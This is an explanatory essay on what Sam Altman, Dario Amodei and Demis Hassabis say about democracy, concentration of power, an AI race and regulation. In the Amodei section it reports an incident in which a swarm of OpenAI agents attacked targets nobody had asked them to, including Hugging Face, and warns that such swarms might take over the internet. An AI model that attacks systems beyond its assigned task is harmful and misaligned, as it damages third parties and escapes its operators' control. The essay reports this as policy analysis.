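# What the heads of AI companies say about democracy and the concentration of power

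## Sam Altman: democratic AI against authoritarian AI

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they compete with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also reached the frontier in July 2026. Most of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though their definitions differ. Their chief executives have said publicly who should control such systems and whose control would be dangerous.

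The heads of AI companies repeatedly express worry about concentration of power, in which a state, a company or a small group gains so much control that nobody else can check or remove it. The debate is about three ways this could happen. A foreign autocracy might develop the most powerful AI first and use it against its own people and its neighbours. A country's own government, even an elected one, might use AI to escape control by voters. A company that builds the systems might become too powerful for any government to restrain.

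Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, explained why AI makes this old problem worse. Ball, a former Trump administration official, heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, but the post gives his own views. A ruler has always needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, and all of them can refuse. If machines do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres earn the revenue, the ruler no longer has to bargain with anyone. People could then keep voting but lose their say. Democratic accountability therefore takes more than holding elections. It is the public's ability, through elections, law or elected officials, to demand reasons from decision-makers and to overrule or remove them.

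### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is best known in this debate for warning about foreign autocracies, but OpenAI began with a fear of Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis runs. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed using general AI for "individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Both emails are among the documents from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman that Internal Tech Emails collected in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

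By 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. They had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars and that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly, with a board of perhaps sixteen people and about a quarter of the influence left to him. On 20 September two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman. They noted that Musk said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" of it, and he might well keep that control once the company came close to building it. OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one, so they thought it a mistake to build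 a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

The same letter also told Altman that its writers did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI connected to his "political goals". Musk broke off the talks that day and resigned as co-chair the following February.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend itself in court, so it had an interest in which ones it selected and how it described them. The wording of the letter does match the court documents. The letter mentions Hassabis only as a rival under suspicion and proves nothing about him. Still, its reasoning that good intentions are no safeguard, and that the company's structure has to make a dictatorship impossible whoever is in charge, applies to Altman as much as to Musk. The issue arose again in 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him within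 days.

OpenAI's founders were already discussing China in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a path for the organisation: a research nonprofit, then a for-profit, then a "Government project (when: ??)".

### Two futures and four measures

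Seven years later, Altman put the foreign threat at the centre of his argument in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post op-ed published on 25 July 2024. He described two possible futures and wrote that there is "no third option". In the first, the United States and its allies advance "a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it". In the second, states or movements that do not share their values use AI "to cement and expand their power".

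Altman then argued that the American lead was real but fragile. As Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, he pointed to the sums that authoritarian governments would spend to catch up, to Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and to China's 2030 target. If such governments took the lead, he expected them to keep the benefits to themselves, force companies to hand over user data, spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons. He asked for a US-led coalition and four measures:

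1. Security. Companies and government should together develop cyberdefences and data-centre protections, so that hackers cannot steal training data or model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model.
2. Infrastructure. Policymakers should work with industry to build far more data centres and power plants. Altman's precedent was broadband, whose early cables had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
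3. Commercial diplomacy. Washington should make its export controls and foreign-investment rules clear, and settle which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
4. Global norms and institutions. Altman floated a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices civilian nuclear energy, and another like ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998 to standardise how people navigate the internet. He also suggested linking national AI safety institutes and giving countries that commit to "democratic AI protocols" a fund for computing capacity.

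Altman's proposals were milder than the slogan. He wanted open-source models for developers in the coalition's countries, a role for the global south and a continuing dialogue with China. Still, he told Axios, in *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, that the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win. Later that year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar coalition, which he called the entente.

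The strongest version of the argument is as follows. Somebody will build very powerful AI, and whoever leads will shape the rules and habits that everyone else inherits. Democracies abuse power too, but courts, newspapers and voters can find the abuse and end it. An autocracy that led in AI could use it to remove all of these checks, perhaps permanently.

### Does a democratic lead mean democratic control?

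That is a good reason to prefer one leader over another, but it does not show that there are only two possibilities. In 2017, OpenAI's founders had described a third, in which one man controls AGI through a company in a democratic country. None of the op-ed's four measures guards against this. Altman concludes that democratic AI leads because the American political system "has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs and academics" to build. Here democracy means the conditions that let companies flourish, rather than a way for the public to decide what they do. The four measures include nothing like the more literal democracy Altman had once considered. In 2016, he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, according to *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* in The New Atlantis.

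The first future also assumes both that the United States leads in AI and that it shares the technology, but it could lead without sharing. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing an unspecified national security concern, barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to suspend them for every customer. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported the alarm abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the episode showed a need to diversify. Anthropic had restored one of the models by early July. Canadians and Europeans, unlike American voters, cannot remove the officials who gave the order, so the decision was no more accountable to them than one by any other foreign government.

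So far, the evidence goes against Altman's forecast that authoritarian states would keep AI to themselves. Nearly all the major Chinese developers publish open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify their models, while OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, as Wheatley (2026) noted in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. This evidence is limited, because a company that is catching up has good reason to give its models away, and Altman was writing about what a regime would do once it led. Still, it shows that a model's country of origin doesn't reliably indicate who can use it.

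### What OpenAI stood to gain

Critics noticed at once that the measures suited Altman's business. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety rules, called the safety part "vaporware" in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. He said Altman sought investments that would benefit his company and, at some distant date, the creation of an international body, but no immediate regulation. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, that Altman wanted the government to subsidise the AI sector as a "national champion", and that every emerging technology sector wants the same. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observed that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but did not mention the people OpenAI had taken it from.

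Altman may be right even though OpenAI stands to benefit, and cyberdefence against foreign spies is worth having whoever profits. But two of the four measures would give OpenAI protection and infrastructure, and a third would give it clearer rules for selling abroad, though those rules might lose it customers. Only the fourth might restrain the company, and Altman named possible models for the body it would set up without saying what powers that body would have.

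OpenAI kept using this argument. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this as an example of race language in Washington. A month later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) contrasted American energy policy with China's approval of ten new nuclear reactors. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the company mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a broader set of policies, which Altman likened to a New Deal. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

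### OpenAI for Countries and the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering "democratic AI" to governments as a product, through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. The company offered them help building data centres, a version of ChatGPT for their citizens and a national start-up fund. In return, partners would help pay for the infrastructure and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. Axios, in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), traced the idea to Altman's op-ed and added that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off.

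One early partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI (2025) described democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles", such as people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". None of these requires elections, so an unelected government could in principle qualify. But of the three, the rule against amassing control is the one such a government has most reason to break, and its subjects have the fewest means of enforcing it.

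OpenAI answers that countries will build on somebody's AI, and that its own gives them "a clear alternative to authoritarian versions". Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Axios that the world was about to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI, and that the company wanted to protect individual freedoms. In a security statement accompanying the programme, OpenAI promised to work with the American officials who run export controls, to approve every person with access to its models, and to review the risks of each new model before deploying it abroad.

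The safeguards in that statement seriously address the fear that a partner might steal the technology or pass it to China. They do little to answer the question about democracy, since none of them sets out what happens if a partner government uses the service against its own citizens. The same statement gives the programme's aim as a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", but it is much easier to verify that the AI is U.S.-built than that it is democratic. There is a reasonable strategic case that an American data centre in the Gulf is better than a Chinese one, but that case doesn't depend on calling the deal democratic.

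### Is there a race?

Altman's case for urgency depends on there being a rival that is trying to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, that almost only Westerners promote the strong version of the story, and that many of them benefit from it through investments and permissive rules. The actual race to AGI, he wrote, is between mostly American companies.

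Transformer's article, which draws on joint work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that China's most comprehensive national plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, which a state drive for AGI would require. The article cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in funding. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

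Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism does not apply to Altman's point in the op-ed that China aims to lead in AI by 2030, which is true and does not depend on AGI. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also say they want to build AGI, and Kimi K3 has shown that the competition in capabilities is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the narrower claim that Beijing is racing for a decisive and permanent advantage, and that America therefore must not slow down. The evidence for such a race is poor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that the US and China are racing to AGI, and it names Altman and Amodei among those who link a more democratic world to democracies building AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that belief in a race could create one, because China may feel compelled to join.

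### From a coalition to a forum

Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" had a different emphasis. He wrote that developers must first solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want over the long run. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. As worded, this limit applies to the United States and OpenAI too.

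In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI compared access to advanced AI with electricity and clean water, and said adults should be able to use AI on their own terms "within broad bounds ...". It wanted almost no new regulation of existing models. For superintelligence, it expected to work with the executive branches of several countries and made "accountability to public institutions" the priority. The plan did not include elected legislatures. OpenAI also released two open-weight models in 2025. In *Open weights and AI for all*, it spoke of AI for "the many" but also offered the models to governments as a way to build on "US-led rails". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta bases far more of his argument on this kind of broad access.

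Altman returned to the op-ed's institutional proposals in 2026. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, as Outlook India reported in *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). At the G7 meeting in France on 17 June he suggested an international forum on standards. Lehane afterwards described it as a place for "the different democratic countries", and the hoped-for result was continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

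Altman set out the plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. A US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". It would also govern the labs and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Axios, in *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, said countries and companies would be certified, with access to models and markets as the incentive to comply. The article's plainest statement on democracy, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), is that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

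This goes well beyond the fourth measure of 2024, because the forum has a function, a sanction and authority over the labs, including OpenAI. The condition for access has also changed from sharing democratic values to following rules, and Altman's model is the IAEA, which rival powers built together during the Cold War. He has not solved the problem of enforcement. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can walk through a uranium plant, whereas outsiders see little of what a company trains inside a data centre. Brookings, in *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, urged governments to accept the offer only if civil society takes part and the results are binding. Axios reported a further worry that large companies can afford certification and start-ups cannot, so the rules would entrench the firms that asked for them.

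Seven weeks after the article, Altman warned against the opposite error in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said some people are so nervous about the risks of AI that they feel a need to protect the world and would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He feared that control would end up with a few companies or people, and wanted "people to deeply control the future". Wheatley, a reporter, interpreted this as a veiled attack on Amodei, though Altman did not say it was. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* presented him as an opponent of government regulation, which is hard to reconcile with what he had written in July. The two positions are compatible if the liberty is for users and the rules apply to the few labs at the frontier. They conflict when users want a dangerous capability, and Altman has not said which of these capabilities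 he would restrict.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Altman described a new pair of possible futures, one "where power is concentrated, decisions are opaque" and one in which AI "works for people", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He now warned first of too much power in too few hands at home, a possibility his op-ed had ruled out. He did not single out any country as the threat. He said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that would keep it from slowing down. Earlier that month he had said of OpenAI, "We do not want to be the only company", as Allen (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*.

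Every version of Altman's plan has called for American leadership and offered the same incentive, access to models that OpenAI and its competitors sell. The plan therefore needs the US government's cooperation, but the day before Altman spoke at the UN, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Altman has not revived the 2016 idea of an elected board or proposed another way for the public to overrule OpenAI. He and Amodei both told the Security Council that they would slow down when safety required it. Both of their companies had released new models in the week before.

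## Dario Amodei: a coalition of democracies, then limits on everyone

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI. He shares Altman's fear of autocracies, but he has explained in more detail how a coalition of democracies might work. Since January 2026 he has also written at length about how democracies and AI companies could abuse AI. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and by it he means millions of copies of an AI, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

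### The entente

In "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay, Amodei expected powerful AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason to think it would also favour democracy, because AI can help either side of a political conflict. If anything, he thought it might help autocrats more, because they rely on propaganda and surveillance and AI improves both. Democracies would therefore have to work for the outcome they wanted.

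Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

The coalition would then use its lead to build military forces that no adversary could hope to defeat, and to offer the benefits of powerful AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, those outside would become more isolated, until even the strongest adversary would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. At best, he wrote, the result could be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

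For this plan to work, the lead must be large and last long enough for other countries to see it and respond. The leading country must share the benefits even though it could keep them. Its rivals must accept the offer, but a government that expects to be permanently outclassed has a strong reason to steal the technology or attack first. Amodei acknowledged that the plan would be very difficult and would need unusually wise decisions about when to threaten and when to share.

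### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied within days in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He believed that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that a race would leave even less time to learn. If the coalition won, it would lose power to a system it could not control. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. He proposed that the United States and China each impose safety standards at home, out of self-interest, and develop "tool AI", meaning systems that do specific jobs and stay under human control.

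Whether Tegmark is right depends mostly on how hard AI is to control and how much time a lead would give democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei denied that AI systems would inevitably, or even probably, turn against people, though he called this a real risk. He also saw the lead as a source of safety, because if chip restrictions held the autocracies back for a few years, democracies could use the time to build more carefully.

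This is a reasonable answer only if the leader slows down, but in proposing the entente, Amodei also urged democracies to scale quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticized Amodei's optimism about control in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but hardly argues for it.

The left-wing magazine Current Affairs instead rejected the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It argued that a democratic government can spy on its citizens and mistreat foreigners, and that the entente would give such governments overwhelming military power before anyone had agreed on limits to its use. In 2024 Amodei's main reply was that AI-powered authoritarianism would be far worse, but by 2026 he had accepted part of the criticism.

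### Four tools and four threats

In the January essay, Amodei began by saying that an autocrat with powerful AI no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, a point Ball later made too. He listed the four tools that worried him most and said how far democracies should be allowed to use each.

| Tool | What powerful AI could do | Amodei's limit for democracies |
|---|---|---|
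| Fully autonomous weapons | Run millions or billions of armed drones that defeat armies or follow every citizen | Legitimate for defence, with great caution and oversight |
| Surveillance | Read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government | No mass surveillance at home |
| Propaganda | Use a personal AI agent to shape someone's opinions over years | No mass propaganda at home |
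| Strategic decision-making | Advise a leader on war, diplomacy and seizing power | Legitimate for defence, with scrutiny and safeguards |

He then ranked the actors who might use these tools, with the most serious threat first:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Amodei added that the Chinese people themselves were the likeliest victims.
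2. Democracies competitive in AI. They have laws that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those laws. He noted that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most cannot build frontier models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run models there.
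4. AI companies. They have the computers, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to "brainwash". They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for them.

Amodei places the United States, which was supposed to lead the entente, in the second group, above the Gulf monarchies, and Anthropic in the last group. He admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies at all, and said that their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny. Still, the ranking is his own judgment, and it is convenient for him that the companies come last. A company that is about to build a country of geniuses might need much less of a state's infrastructure than companies do now.

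Amodei also considered two reasons the danger might be smaller. Nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but he feared that powerful AI could find hidden submarines or disable warning satellites. Defensive AI might stop an attack, but only if the defender's AI was about as good as the attacker's. Even if rival blocs held one another off, each could still repress its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

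Amodei says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rule forbids mass surveillance at home, but someone still has to decide which uses it forbids in practice. American law may not help in one case Amodei described, because the government could probably record all conversations in public without violating the Constitution. Nobody could once have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who is loyal. He supported new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Anthropic and the Pentagon were soon in dispute over limits of this kind.

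In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei suggested how to enforce the rule. Autonomous weapons would have to obey court orders and legislation, and perhaps judges would hold an off switch. The government could not use such weapons at home or buy people's data in bulk to analyse it. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. These proposals are a better answer to Current Affairs than the 2024 essay was, because they would also bind democracies. But they would have to get through legislatures and courts, and Amodei fears the weakening of both.

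### When the economy no longer needs the voters

A government might also stop listening to its citizens without using any of the four tools. Amodei argued that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, which gives people leverage. If AI does most of the work, people lose that leverage, and the "implicit social contract of democracy may stop working", he wrote. A small group with enormous wealth could then use its influence to control government policy.

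Amodei compared Elon Musk's fortune with that of John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, to show how concentrated wealth had already become. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of US GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Musk had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote, or 2.3% of GDP, and AI had not yet had most of its economic effect.

Amodei then imagined AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses with $3 trillion in yearly revenue and a total value of about $30 trillion. Someone who owned a tenth of that would have $3 trillion, equal to 10% of today's GDP or about five times Rockefeller's fortune. If AI also made the economy grow 15% a year, in the middle of the range Amodei considers possible, GDP would double in five years and the same fortune would equal about 5% of it.

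These figures compare someone's total wealth with what a country produces in a year, so they give a sense of scale but don't measure political power. The loss of leverage is also a separate problem from the size of the largest fortunes, because a country could tax its billionaires heavily and still have a population whose work is no longer needed. Votes and courts might be enough to protect people, as they protect many pensioners who cannot strike. But pensioners have always lived alongside workers who can, and no democracy has ever had a population in which almost nobody could strike.

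Amodei's remedies address the money more directly than the leverage. He favoured progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and said that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In June he added universal basic income and accounts that would give everyone a share of capital. A guaranteed income would help people live, but they would depend on the government that paid it. Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, according to the technology critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

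### From transparency to a slower pace

Amodei's views on regulation changed quickly during 2026. In January he wanted companies to disclose their safety tests and incidents, and thought stricter rules should wait for stronger evidence. He wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down. He thought development could be slowed only slightly, using time gained through chip restrictions.

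By June, Amodei wanted binding rules, writing that the risks had become undeniable after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could do in cyberattacks. He modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly in the United States. Independent experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The law would limit this power to the four dangers to prevent officials from favouring some companies or punishing others.

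He also revised the coalition. Members would still share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend each other, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met these standards. The entente of 2024 had offered benefits in return for support, whereas the new version would also set conditions for its founding democracies. Amodei did not say who would expel a powerful member that broke the conditions.

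On 12 September he called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In six to twelve months, he warned, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

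- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

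Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman told his employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Donald Trump rejected the calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026).

Amodei now agrees with much of what Tegmark said two years earlier. If AI could advance faster than our ability to control it, winning the race doesn't make the winner safe. They still disagree about whether to build the technology. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger, and that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to learn from.

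His January objection still matters, though. He believes a coordinated slowdown can preserve the American lead, but it would mean giving up some of the fast scaling the entente relied on. The lead would then depend more on chip restrictions, and Kimi K3 reached the frontier in July, which suggests that those restrictions may protect the lead for less time than he hoped.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build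 powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, a judgment his wording leaves to Anthropic.

### "The right combination of governments"

The day after the September essay appeared, CBS broadcast an interview in which Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He answered, "To the right combination of governments." When she asked whether he would hand over the company, he said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about "handing over", but suggested that several elected governments might together exercise "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the exchange in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026).

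This idea follows from Amodei's ranking of threats. If both democratic governments and AI companies are dangerous when unchecked, it makes sense to have several governments watch the companies and one another. It would also give people outside the United States some say, which they lacked when Washington cut off their access to Anthropic's models in June. But Amodei said it would be "the work of years", and in January he had written that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. On his own timetable, the technology could arrive before the institutions meant to govern it. Lovely concluded that Amodei treats the involvement of elected governments as a welcome extra for later.

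### Handing decisions to AI

In late November, the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. The article also mentioned an Anthropic slide from several years earlier, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

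Executives at companies that compete with Anthropic had been defending human control in public, though none of them named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Some AI leaders told Axios privately that they feared such talk would increase the public backlash against the whole industry.

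The claims about employees and the old slide do not establish what Amodei believes. Axios also cited his own statements, and they support its account unevenly:

- In a New York Times interview of February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that people would really want AI to handle them. This is the strongest evidence for the report, though he was talking about particular kinds of decisions.
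- Axios wrote that he had said AI "should oversee research". In the remark it quoted, from November 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give people orders. He did not say that they ought to.
- In "Machines of Loving Grace" he did imagine an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. He offered it as one possibility among several, including a universal basic income, and warned that all of them had many possible problems. In the same essay he wrote that he was not suggesting replacing judges with AI.
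- He told CBS that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In June, however, he had proposed that such weapons answer to courts and senior officers.

Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that he had constantly written about the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. He called government by AI a "terrible idea", for the same reasons he opposes autocracy, and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reported that he distinguished government by AI from automating tasks such as driving, designing medicines and writing software.

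His published work mostly supports the denial. The distinction is clear for driving, but less clear for a system that decides who receives medical treatment or public money, since whoever makes those decisions is also governing. Elected officials could set the rules and let AI apply them, but if the AI's judgment were much better than theirs, they might gradually stop overruling it.

Lovely's more basic objection was that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all. He doubted that any public would vote for machines designed to replace its labour or for recursive self-improvement. Amodei's proposed laws would let elected governments block a dangerous model and limit how quickly AI improves itself, but he has not proposed a vote on whether companies should build powerful AI.

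## Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk: international science, open release and competition

Altman and Amodei both want democracies to lead in advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long hoped to avoid a race. He would like scientists from around the world to take the last steps to AGI together, in an institution like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he told the Guardian in 2023 that AI also needed counterparts to the IAEA and to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

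He repeated the wish in Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," he said. He imagined philosophers, social scientists and economists working with technologists to decide what people want from AI. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The writer Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), said such conditional support is easy to express because nobody expects the others to agree soon.

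Hassabis gives up little by making the promise, but it separates him from Amodei. When the two shared a stage in Davos, both wished for more time, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Amodei again proposed chip restrictions, which he said would leave only him and Hassabis competing, and they could work that out. Hassabis's plan needs China to agree, which is hard to combine with Amodei's plan to take China out of the race. A country that cannot buy chips has less reason to trust the countries withholding them, though it may also have more reason to want a deal.

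### Why the race continues

Hassabis blames competition between companies and between the United States and China. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind and loses its influence over how others build AGI, while the danger remains. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement, he compared the problem to climate change and said falling cooperation "doesn't bode well" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). In April 2026, Fortune quoted him describing Google DeepMind as "only one actor" alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs.

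This is a real collective-action problem, but every lab can use the same reasoning to justify continuing. At Davos, Hassabis also described with some pride how he had brought a start-up's intensity back to Google and was shipping models into its products faster and faster.

### From CERN to a Wall Street regulator

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, which sets and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan is more modest than a CERN for AI, which would have replaced the race with a joint project, because the companies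 would go on racing while the standards body inspected what they release.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. Models that scored lower, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, secure their systems, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

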